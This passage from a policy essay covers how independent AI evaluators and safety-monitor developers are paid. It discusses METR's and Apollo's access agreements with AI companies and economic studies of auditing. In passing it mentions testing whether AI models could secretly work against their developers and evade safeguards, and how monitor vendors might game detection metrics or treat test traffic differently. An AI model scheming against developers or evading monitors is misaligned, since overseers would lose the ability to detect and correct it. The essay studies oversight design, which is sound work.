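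Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleges that METR has this problem because Anthropic shares help fund its donors. Protos reported the claim without checking it. METR's public list of supporters includes neither of the two organisations Bass names, although the list is incomplete. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing which of its large donors hold shares in the companies it assesses.

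*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, for sharing funders and staff. One METR board member, for instance, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Two evaluators with the same donor may be slow to criticise each other, and both would lose income if that donor changed its priorities. Sharing a donor does not, however, make them lenient towards AI companies.

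### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

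| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitors | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo talks to, and can withhold information on security, technical or intellectual property grounds |
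| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's policy rules out taking a fee for its role. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the other three. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. An evaluator that a client might buy has a reason to please that client even if it receives no fee.

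Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

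These are reasonable protections, but OpenAI still controls much of the evidence. Its employees may also be nervous about helping outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed their account.

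Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, which are weaker terms than SecureBio usually has. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, which comes with laptops, office space and access close to an employee's. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's reports, but can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

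Even so, METR's first large report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research appeared with some of its key findings removed. METR said so openly in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Companies had similar control over METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

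METR took no money for either report, so a fee cannot have caused the removals. Changing who pays will not give an evaluator access to a model or the right to publish. A funder has to secure those separately, by contract or by law.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many of them to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules, while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

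Under the new rules, a random draw assigned an auditor to each plant. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Technical staff then repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings more closely.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, which are fine particles such as soot. Repeat checks found that the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups and were more truthful about the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

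The plants' pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual spread between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment meant that plants could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. But an auditor with a fixed fee and no supervision could have saved money by skipping the visit and inventing the readings, which the repeat checks made risky. Repeat checks might also have helped under the old rules, although auditors would still have had a reason to please their clients. Anyone who copies only the central pool is relying on a part the researchers did not test by itself.

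Gujarat also had advantages that AI evaluators lack. A second team can repeat a pollution reading in an afternoon and compare it with a legal limit. The correct result of an AI evaluation is much harder to establish, and two careful teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same job, whereas a random draw among AI evaluators might assign a cybersecurity team to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses.

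### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund for AI evaluation, meaning money collected from many payers and paid out by a body that none of them controls. An oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified and review their work, while a fund administrator would collect the money and select, assign and pay the evaluators. The administrator would sit within the oversight body but have its own governing board, with no seats for AI companies or evaluators.

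A law would require AI companies to pay in advance. Each company would fall into a broad fee band based on how much evaluation its models were likely to need, and a sliding scale would reduce fees for smaller companies. A public authority would approve the fund's budget and fees, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

The administrator would divide the money between five accounts:

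| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | The planned evaluations |
| Protected reserve | Repeat studies, retests and responses to incidents |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable tests and grants for new evaluators |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across the industry |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits |

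The reserve is probably the most valuable of these for safety. Neither the companies that paid into it nor the original evaluator could veto its use. When companies pay for their own evaluations, one with a favourable report has little reason to buy a second opinion.

To win an assignment, an evaluator would submit a plan that sets out its methods and price. A committee would first reject plans with inadequate expertise or security, then compare the costs of the rest. If several evaluators were suitable, the work would rotate between them or go to the best bid. The company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose the replacement. Unlike a random draw from a single list, this process would avoid assigning virology work to cybersecurity specialists.

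The administrator would pay the evaluator in stages, such as when the evaluator had collected its data, handed over its evidence and submitted its report. It would make each payment only if qualified staff had followed the approved plan. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could hardly reward or punish an evaluator for them.

In the renewal formula, this brings r₁ close to r₀. The evaluator's income still depends on use, because an evaluator that wins more assignments earns more, but a company pays nothing extra for another test within its band. That combination suits ordinary evaluations, which companies should not avoid to save money. For a hidden test, the administrator would have to pay the evaluator a fixed sum and ration the attempts itself.

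Staged payment also leaves room for poor work, because an evaluator can follow a weak plan, reach every stage and find nothing. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body catch this by reviewing a random sample of evaluations, the most important ones, and any that drew a credible complaint. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one that failed repeatedly would get no new assignments.

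### Precedents for compulsory fees

Governments already make companies pay for checks on themselves, though seldom in quite this form.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who carries out or chooses the check |
|---|---|---|
| US audit oversight | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects auditors, but companies still choose their own auditor |
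| US drug approval | Drug companies, through fees | Staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| British "skilled person" review | The financial firm under review | An outside reviewer appointed by the regulator or by the firm |
| Health Effects Institute, on air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Research and review committees separate from the funders |

The PCAOB levy shows that a legal duty to pay can fund a permanent overseer, since companies that do not pay face legal action. But the levy funds the overseer, and auditors still depend on their clients for their fees. The levy is therefore a better model for Kalkar and colleagues' oversight body than for the fund that would pay evaluators.

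The FDA's fees show how to pay for staff when the workload is uneven. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 raised about a third of fee income from applications for new drugs and the rest from yearly charges on products and factories. Since October 2017, application fees have supplied a fifth, and a yearly programme fee on approved drugs has supplied the rest. If applications fall by 30 per cent, the FDA now loses about 6 per cent of its fee income that year, compared with 10 per cent under the old split.

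A fund that pays for AI evaluations could charge companies each year for the models they have in service, and little or nothing for each new evaluation. Evaluators could then have a steady income to keep specialists on staff between releases. A company would also save little or nothing by claiming that a new model had changed too little to need testing.

A drug company cannot take its application to a more lenient American agency, which removes the main weakness of having the auditee pay. But the industry as a whole still has influence. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates with drug companies over targets, including how quickly it reviews applications. Companies that pay for a service tend to want it faster, and AI companies already give evaluators very little time.

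### Free-riding and capture

Koivula and Tlaie suggest a fund that could start without a law. The leading AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending. An independent nonprofit would select and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring in the first members.

A voluntary fund can start sooner, but each company has a reason to let the others pay. Suppose ten AI companies could set up a $50m evaluation programme that would be worth $8m to each, because an accident at one would damage trust in all. If each paid $5m, each would gain $3m. But if the benefits are proportional to spending, one company's $5m adds only $0.8m to its own benefit. Each company therefore does better by not paying, whatever the others do.

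The fund could refuse to evaluate companies that do not pay. That would put pressure to pay on companies whose customers want an independent report, but it would leave the least careful companies unexamined. A levy set by law would avoid this problem within one country, but it would miss developers abroad unless the law also covered anyone selling models in that country.

Voluntary funders can also leave. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts, through an irrevocable trust. The trust started with $130m for six years, and its trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end early. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still needs Meta to top up the trust when the money runs low. The renewal problem therefore remains, although renewals are six years apart instead of one.

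Compulsory fees remove that threat, but they give AI companies a reason to seek control of the fund. Evaluators that once tried to please several clients would all depend on one administrator. If AI companies persuaded it to prefer quick, narrow tests, no evaluator could support itself by running any other kind. Fixed terms for committee members, published rules and an appeals process would help. A second source of income, such as grants or government contracts, would also help evaluators stay open if they lost the fund's support.

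Finding independent staff is harder, because few people understand the most advanced AI systems well, and many of them have worked for an AI company, hope to, or hold shares in one. Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone who directly holds shares in a company, or has a close relative who does, from working on its evaluation. They offer no comparable remedy for shared political or ideological views, and call for more research on those.

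### Paying for violations found

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying evaluators a bounty for each violation would fail, even though it rewards them for finding fault and so might look like the opposite of auditee-pays. In their model, AI companies must use private regulators, who choose whether to invest in good detection methods. Companies see that choice before deciding whether to take care.

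Good detection costs the evaluator 1 unit and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while poor detection costs nothing and catches none. The government has 1.2 units to spend per company. Under a bounty, it pays only when the evaluator catches an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it always pays, but takes the money back if it later learns that the evaluator missed something. Putting these values into their formulas gives the evaluator the following profits:

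| How AI companies behave | Bounty, good detection | Bounty, poor detection | Vigilant, good detection | Vigilant, poor detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when detection is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Once an evaluator has good methods, companies behave safely and the evaluator has no violations to collect bounties on, so it stops investing and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not help, because there is nothing to catch in that row. Raising it from 1.2 units to ten would make good detection very profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but good detection would still lose 1 unit against companies that adapt.

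The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence even when nothing goes wrong. In the last row, it works as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of good detection. An unconditional flat payment would fail because good and bad evaluators would both receive it, and the bad ones would have lower costs. This is another reason a pooled fund needs repeat checks, which the next section treats as a contract term.

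The first row shows a weakness of the vigilant incentive. If companies are always safe, a lazy evaluator earns more than a diligent one, and nobody notices until some company changes its behaviour. The government also has to discover missed violations in some other way, such as through incident reports or its own tests. Bova and colleagues' results come from a model, with no data on real evaluators. But AI companies closely watch what their evaluators can detect, so the warning about bounties seems sound. Kalkar and colleagues also oppose paying more for more failures. Small bonuses for outsiders who break a monitor are less risky, as long as they are not the evaluators' main income.

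### Insurers, governments and donors

An insurer that covers an AI company has a reason to want an accurate report, because it pays the claims. Inspection and insurance have been combined before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to AI companies that undergo credible evaluations.

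However, insurers care only about losses they would have to cover. Suppose a policy pays at most $500m, and a good evaluation would cut the yearly chance of a $50bn disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The evaluation is worth $250m a year to society but saves the insurer only $2.5m, so the insurer would refuse to pay $5m for it. Boiler explosions were frequent and local, so insurers could learn the risks and pay for most of the damage. Insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude some AI risks. They could reasonably pay for tests of common, limited harms, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information.

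A government can consider harm to everyone and can compel access by law. Governments already pay for some evaluation, including biological tests under a European Commission contract. But public budgets change with elections, and government pay scales make it hard to hire people AI companies also want. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body might need protection from political shifts and salary caps. A government may also be a large customer of the company under evaluation, or want its national companies to beat foreign competitors.

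Donors can act fastest. They supported METR for years before any American state required an audit, and they can fund work that no client would buy. But they cannot force a company to cooperate, and they are free to stop giving.

| Payer | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated company | Private advice on faults it wants to fix | It can replace a critical evaluator |
| Insurer | Common harms within the policy's limit | It ignores losses above that limit |
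| Government | Severe risks and work that needs legal powers | Politics, low pay and its own interests |
| Donor | New methods and early work | Money may stop, or depend on AI share prices |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Regular evaluations that the law requires | Capture of the administrator |

A mixture is safer than any one of these. A pooled fund could pay for required evaluations, and donors or a government could pay a few evaluators to check the fund's work.

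### What the law requires so far

Illinois has passed the strongest American AI audit law, but the audited company still pays the auditor. From January 2028, AI developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue must commission independent audits and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). This guarantees evaluators some business, because companies can no longer avoid criticism by having no audit. But companies can still look for a more lenient auditor each year, and new firms may enter the market to meet that demand.

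California's SB 813 will let the state recognise evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require any AI company to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut is running a pilot in which the state can select up to five evaluators. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment by a licensed evaluator every six months. Licensing can exclude unqualified evaluators, but the qualified ones would still compete for clients if companies chose their own evaluators.

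Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026. NPR reported that it includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC noted that the accord left open how to fund these evaluators, what access they would have and whom they would report to.

Before any legislature acts, a group of companies could reduce the problem by letting an outside body choose the evaluator, paying that body several years in advance and giving up the right to cancel after a bad report. The agreement would also have to guarantee the evaluator's access and the publication of its reports. In Illinois, lawyers would need to check whether a company has still "commissioned" an audit if someone else chose the auditor.

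## Keeping the tool developer's effort up under a fixed fee

A funder who cuts the link between payment and use removes some bad incentives and some useful ones. For example, an AI company that cannot choose its evaluator cannot reward a lenient one, but the evaluator, like any tool developer on a fixed fee, can still do the minimum and be paid. The funder has to use the contract to replace the useful incentives.

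### What each form of payment rewards

The imaginary monitor from earlier costs its developer £6m a year plus £0.10 per unit of 1,000 checks, and sells 20m units. The table shows how three events would change the developer's yearly profit. The improvement costs £1m and attracts 5m more units. The clean-up costs £0.3m and stops customers' systems from sending 5m units of duplicate checks. The growth in traffic comes from customers' AI agents running for longer, which the developer does nothing to cause.

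| Contract | Improvement wins 5m units | Clean-up removes 5m units | Traffic grows by 10m units |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 per unit | +£1.0m | −£2.3m | +£4.0m |
| £8m plus £0.10 per unit | −£1.0m | −£0.3m | £0 |
| £10m fixed | −£1.5m | +£0.2m | −£1.0m |
| £0.50 per unit, but at least £8m | +£1.0m | −£1.8m | +£4.0m |

Per-use pay makes the improvement worthwhile, but it pays four times as much for growth that the developer did not cause, and the developer loses money when it removes waste. Under the fixed fee, the developer loses the £1m it spends on the improvement and another £0.5m on computing for the new users. Adding a payment equal to the marginal cost removes the loss on new users, but the developer still earns nothing for the improvement.

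A fixed fee also rewards every saving, including harmful ones. Switching to a smaller model that halved computing costs would save the developer £1m a year at 20m units, even if the smaller model missed more attacks. A developer paid per use would save the same £1m, and would risk losing customers only if they noticed the missed attacks, which often leave no trace. Per-use pay therefore rewards speed and easy installation, which customers can see, better than it rewards detection.

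### How revenue decoupling works

Regulators of American electricity and gas companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They want these utilities to help customers save energy, but a utility normally earns more when customers use more. Revenue decoupling fixes the utility's income in advance and adjusts prices so that the utility receives that amount. *Revenue Regulation and Decoupling* (2016), a guide from the Regulatory Assistance Project, an energy policy organisation, explains how to do this.

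The regulator adds up the utility's expenses, taxes and a permitted return on its investment to get the allowed revenue, then divides that by expected sales to set the price. Under traditional regulation, the price stays fixed until the next full review, and the utility keeps whatever it collects. Wires and meters cost hardly more to run when customers use more power, and a separate charge usually covers fuel, so nearly all the income from an extra sale is profit.

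With decoupling, the regulator compares the money collected with the allowed revenue, usually once a year, and corrects the difference in the next period:

next year's price = (allowed revenue + last year's shortfall) / expected sales

Suppose the allowed revenue is £100m and the regulator expects sales of 1,000m kilowatt-hours (kWh), which gives a price of 10p per kWh. Customers then use 5 per cent less, so the utility collects £95m and recovers the missing £5m the following year. If the regulator expects sales to stay at 950m kWh, the new price is £105m / 950m, or about 11.05p. If customers had instead used 5 per cent more, the utility would have collected £105m and returned £5m.

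If every household cut back by 5 per cent, one that had used 3,000 kWh would pay £285 in the first year and £315 in the second, compared with £300 before. It would still save on fuel, which this example leaves out. A similar household that could not cut back would pay about £332 in the second year. Critics therefore worry about poorer customers, who may be unable to afford insulation or better appliances.

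The customer still pays for each unit, so decoupling cuts only the link between use and the utility's income. Some utilities have instead stabilised their income with a high fixed charge and a very low price per unit, which also weakens the link between use and what the customer pays. *Revenue decoupling and energy consumption* (von Loessl and Wetzel, 2019) compared both methods across 209 American utilities from 2001 to 2015. Electricity use was about 3.75 per cent lower with decoupling and nearly 5 per cent higher with high fixed charges. The second figure is uncertain because only about 1 per cent of the observations had such charges, but it fits the general advice to keep a price per attempt for hidden tests and to drop the price per check for monitors.

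Many regulators also let the allowed revenue rise with the number of customers. A utility then earns more when it connects a new home, but not when that home uses more electricity. The funder of a monitor could similarly pay the developer a set amount for each AI company that installs the monitor and keeps it running. The amount would have to depend on the company's size, or the developer would prefer many small customers to one large one. The funder would also have to stop companies from splitting one account into several.

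### Effects on energy saving and bills

Utilities seem to spend more on energy-saving programmes after decoupling. In *Effects of Electric Utility Decoupling on Energy Efficiency*, Kahn-Lang (2016) used data on 218 utilities from 2001 to 2010 and found that decoupled utilities spent more on such programmes and that their households used less electricity. Von Loessl and Wetzel cite another analysis, of data from 2007 to 2011, in which decoupled utilities spent about four times as much on energy efficiency as other utilities.

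It is less clear that customers used less energy as a result. States that adopt decoupling often order their utilities to save energy at the same time, so a simple comparison counts the effects of both as effects of decoupling. Brucal and Tarui (2019), in *Revenue decoupling for electric utilities*, tried to reduce this problem by matching each decoupled utility with others whose prices and sales had followed almost the same path over the previous year. They found no significant change in household use. When von Loessl and Wetzel added spending on energy-saving programmes to their calculation, they found no significant link between that spending and a utility's sales. A funder should therefore not treat a developer's research budget as proof of a better tool.

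The yearly corrections to customers' bills have mostly been small. ACEEE's *A Decade of Decoupling for US Energy Utilities* (2012), from a group that promotes energy efficiency, covers 1,244 corrections, including both refunds and surcharges, most of them within 2 per cent of the retail price. *The Distribution of U.S. Electric Utility Revenue Decoupling Rate Impacts* (Cappers, Satchwell and colleagues, 2021) covers 21 utilities from 2005 to 2017. In that study, 54 per cent of corrections were within 1 per cent, but 64 per cent were surcharges. After one surcharge, the chance of another the next year was 86 per cent.

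Prices rose by more than those corrections would suggest. *The effects of utility revenue decoupling on electricity prices* (Brucal and Tarui, 2021), a later version of their study, extends the data to 2019 and finds that in the first year after decoupling, a utility's household prices grew about 4 percentage points faster than those at matched utilities. Prices also went up more readily than they came down. A likely reason, given in the earlier draft, is that many states let the allowed revenue rise between full reviews to cover inflation or new investment. A funder that agrees to a "fixed" fee with a generous formula for increases can likewise end up paying more than the initial fee. RAP suggests a full review every three to five years.

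A funder of safety tools should not copy decoupling's surcharge, because an AI company can drop a monitor much more easily than a household can leave its electricity company. Suppose a monitor's allowed revenue is £10m, from 20m units at £0.50, and a customer that uses 6m units leaves at the start of the year. The developer collects £7m. To recover the missing £3m on top of the next year's £10m, it would have to charge £0.93 for each of the remaining 14m units, which would drive out more customers. RAP notes that many regulators leave the largest customers out of decoupling for this reason. It also describes how Maine dropped its scheme after a recession cut sales and produced large surcharges. Because there are so few AI companies to share the cost, a third party should cover any shortfall.

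Cappers and colleagues expect some utilities to lose interest in decoupling as electric cars push up electricity sales, because decoupling would require them to refund the extra income. Developers of AI monitors may react the same way. Those that expect use to double will prefer to be paid per check, so a funder who offers only a fixed fee may attract mainly developers that expect weak demand.

### Why removing a disincentive is not enough

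Critics of decoupling usually argue that guaranteeing a utility's income removes its reason to discourage energy saving but gives it no reason to promote it. Supporters largely accept this. NRDC's *The Evidence Is In*, by an environmental group that campaigns for decoupling, says that decoupling does not guarantee more conservation. RMI's *Revenue Decoupling*, updated in September 2026 by an energy research group, says that decoupling alone is unlikely to override a utility's other incentives.

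One of those incentives is that utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have more reason to build a power station than to run a programme that would make it unnecessary. ACEEE therefore advises states to add a reward for meeting energy-saving targets. Suppose the utility in the example could run a programme that cuts sales by 5 per cent and, for simplicity, costs nothing to run. The regulator might offer a £1m bonus for it.

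| | No bonus | £1m bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Without decoupling | −£5m | −£4m |
| With decoupling | £0 | +£1m |

The bonus would have to exceed £5m to work without decoupling. RAP adds that a large reward based on spending can lead utilities to spend heavily on measures that save little, since these earn the reward without reducing sales. Kahn-Lang's model also supports combining decoupling with a bonus, because decoupled utilities in the model invest more in energy saving when their shareholders gain from it.

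Decoupling guarantees a utility's revenue but not its profit, so the utility still has an incentive to cut costs, because it keeps the savings until the next review. Critics cited by Brucal and Tarui argue that decoupled utilities lose this incentive, but that seems right only where the regulator raises the allowed revenue whenever costs rise. A developer on a fixed fee also has a strong reason to cut costs, and the danger is that it will cut work that nobody checks.

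### Paying for what the funder can measure

A bonus for results, meant to keep up a developer's effort, can lead the developer to neglect work the bonus doesn't reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

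In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks. A bonus for one task makes it more expensive for the worker to spend time on the others. If the employer can measure only one of two tasks and the worker does not mind risk, their formula for the best bonus comes down to

best bonus = value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × amount of it displaced)

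The values are for one more hour of each task. The last term is the number of hours of unmeasured work lost for each extra hour of measured work. Suppose an hour spent improving a monitor's detection of known attacks is worth £200 to the funder, and an hour spent searching for new kinds of attack is worth £300. If each extra hour on known attacks displaces half an hour of searching, the best bonus is £50 an hour, a quarter of what the work is worth. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the formula gives −£40, and the funder should pay no bonus. If an hour on known attacks instead made searching easier, so that the developer did an extra 0.1 of an hour of it, the best bonus would be £230. When the measure is noisy and the developer dislikes risk, any bonus should be smaller.

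Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to builders. A homeowner cannot easily measure a builder's attention to detail, and the job is worth little without it. In their model the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind risk, because a bonus would draw all the builder's attention to the deadline. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctuality, and they explain this by saying that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

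Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for fixed pay depends on the worker making some effort without a bonus. They assume that people like to work up to a point and will divide that time among tasks as the employer asks. A nonprofit evaluator whose staff chose the job because they worry about AI probably fits that assumption. A security company with other products may not, since it could move its best engineers to work for customers who pay by volume. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict outside work most tightly when performance in the main job is hard to measure. A funder could require a minimum number of named staff to work only on the monitor, though it would learn little from a list of names about how hard they work.

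They also show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. One company could run the monitor's servers, with large penalties for failures, while a separate team received a fixed grant to look for new attacks. But each could blame the other when an attack got through.

### Catches and false alarms

A monitor's developer can raise the detection rate by making the monitor flag more requests, without improving it. Most monitors give each request a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width, and a customer handles ten million requests a year, nearly all harmless. The contract pays £5,000 for each percentage point of harmful requests caught above 50 per cent. The last column deducts £4 for each false alarm, roughly the cost of five minutes of a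 reviewer's time.

| Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | False alarms a year | Bonus for catches only | Bonus after deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 58.4% | 1,000 | £42,000 | £38,000 |
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 10,000 | £150,000 | £110,000 |
| 1% | 94.6% | 100,000 | £223,000 | −£177,000 |
| 5% | 98.9% | 500,000 | £245,000 | −£1,755,000 |

Every row describes the same monitor at a different threshold. A developer paid only for catches would choose the bottom row or a threshold that flags even more requests, and the customer's staff would face some 42,000 hours of reviews. With the deduction, the developer earns the most in the second row. It can then increase its bonus only by separating harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, which is what the funder wants. A simpler contract could fix the share of harmless requests that the monitor may flag and pay for catches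 at that level.

Both rates have to be measured on cases the developer has not seen, or the developer will tune the monitor to the test. Fresh harmful cases are expensive, so the sample will be small and luck will affect the score. With 500 cases, a monitor that catches 80 per cent in the long run could easily score from 76.5 to 83.5 per cent. Measuring the false alarm rate takes a much larger sample because false alarms are rare. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, 10,000 harmless requests would usually produce between 5 and 16 false alarms, which is too wide a range to base a payment on. With 100,000 requests, the range would usually be between 80 and 120.

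If the monitor scores lower than last year, running an old, unchanged version on the same cases would help show whether harder cases are the only reason. If the old version's score falls by ten points and the current version's by two, the developer has kept up fairly well. But no sample can include an attack that nobody has thought of, and a missed scam lowers the percentage as much as a missed request for a biological weapon unless the contract weights them differently.

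### Speed, availability and support

A contract can require the developer to respond to a new attack within a set time. The clock would start when someone reports the attack and stop when the updated monitor catches it. This rewards quick repairs but gives the developer no reason to look for attacks itself. The developer might also block the exact wording of the reported attack and leave close variants untouched. The tester should therefore try variants a few weeks later and repeat the false-alarm test, since a hasty repair may block harmless requests. An average repair time can hide the worst delays. A developer that fixes nine trivial problems in a day each and a dangerous one in 60 days averages about seven days.

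Utilities show why availability needs its own term. A utility normally has an extra reason to restore power quickly after a storm, because it earns nothing from customers who are cut off. RAP acknowledges that decoupling can remove this reason, since customers later make up the lost revenue. It suggests excluding customers without power from the allowed revenue calculation, or penalizing utilities for the number and length of power cuts. The English antibiotic contracts similarly measure whether companies supply what they have guaranteed.

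If the imaginary monitor failed for a day, a developer paid per use would lose about £22,000 in profit, while one on a fixed fee of £10m a year would save about £5,500 in computing costs. Deducting a day's fee, about £27,400, would leave the fixed-fee developer about £22,000 worse off as well. The deduction should probably be larger, because attackers can do a great deal of damage in a day without a monitor.

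Under heavy load, a monitor might skip checks or let requests through after a delay, while an ordinary measure of availability still showed 100 per cent. Random tests would reveal this if they sent harmless requests that the monitor should flag through customers' own systems. The contract should state whether the AI system stops or carries on when the monitor fails. Otherwise the developer may choose whichever produces fewer complaints.

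Support is harder to measure. If the contract rewards closing help requests quickly, staff will close them before solving the problem. Customer satisfaction ratings are better at revealing slow replies and difficult installation, but customers may be happiest with a monitor that rarely flags anything. The funder could instead pay a fixed sum for each new customer whose monitor catches a set of test attacks six months after installation. This covers the cost of helping new customers, which the developer would otherwise bear under a fixed fee, but it does little for customers who joined years ago.

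### Repeat checks and withheld pay

Developers that report their own results need someone to check them at random, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. Whether a check deters neglect depends on the chance of being caught and on how much the developer would lose:

smallest effective penalty = money saved by neglect / (chance of a check × chance that the check finds it)

If skipping upkeep saves £1m a year, the funder checks one year in four, and a check finds neglect 80 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed £5m. That is half the annual fee in the example, and a small company might not be able to pay it. Checking every year reduces the figure to £1.25m. Frequent checks with moderate penalties are therefore more practical than rare checks with huge penalties, unless each check is very expensive.

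Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence when testing AI than when measuring pollution. If both teams use the same published attacks, they will miss the same weaknesses, so their results will agree. The second team should design its own test cases. A developer may also recognise test traffic and handle it more carefully, so the test requests should resemble the customer's usual traffic.

Withholding part of the fee until the results are in makes penalties easier to collect, because the funder already has the money. But a single pass mark can punish good work. Suppose the developer loses the withheld sum if its monitor catches fewer than 90 per cent of 500 test attacks. A monitor that catches 91 per cent in the long run would fail about one time in five, and one that catches 89 per cent would pass about one time in four. A developer far below the mark may also stop trying for the year.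 A payment that rises gradually with the score avoids both problems, although the developer still receives something for a monitor that is not good enough to use. The contract can deal with that by setting a minimum standard below which it can be ended.

The funder also has an incentive problem, since it saves money when the developer fails. An outside tester should judge the result, and any money withheld should go into a fund for better tests or a rival tool. The withheld share also has to be low enough that a small developer can afford to wait for it.

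### Keeping room for rivals

The threat of replacement can motivate a developer to do work that no measure captures, but only if another developer could realistically take over. Funding only one developer makes this less likely over time. Rivals struggle to sell a monitor when the funded one is free. The funded developer also collects records of real attacks that its competitors never see, and its customers build their systems around its software.

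Suppose 60 AI companies would each have to spend £50,000 to change monitors, or £3m in total. Over a three-year contract, switching makes sense only if a rival is £1m a year cheaper, or better by an equivalent amount. The existing developer can let its monitor decline by almost that much and still deserve to keep the contract. Requiring a standard connection, so that customers can change monitors by altering a few settings, might cut the cost to £5,000 each and the yearly margin to £100,000.

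The developer's effort also depends on who owns the tool. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a worker who owns an asset has a reason to look after it, whereas one who uses somebody else's may wear it out to earn a bonus. A developer that owns its monitor will maintain the code, but can take it away when the contract ends. If the funder owns the code and the attack records, a new developer can take over more easily, but the old one has less reason to keep them in good order. Since it is easier to check whether records are complete than whether code is well written, the funder could leave the code with the developer and require it to deposit the attack records every few months, in a form that rivals can use and with customers' private information removed.

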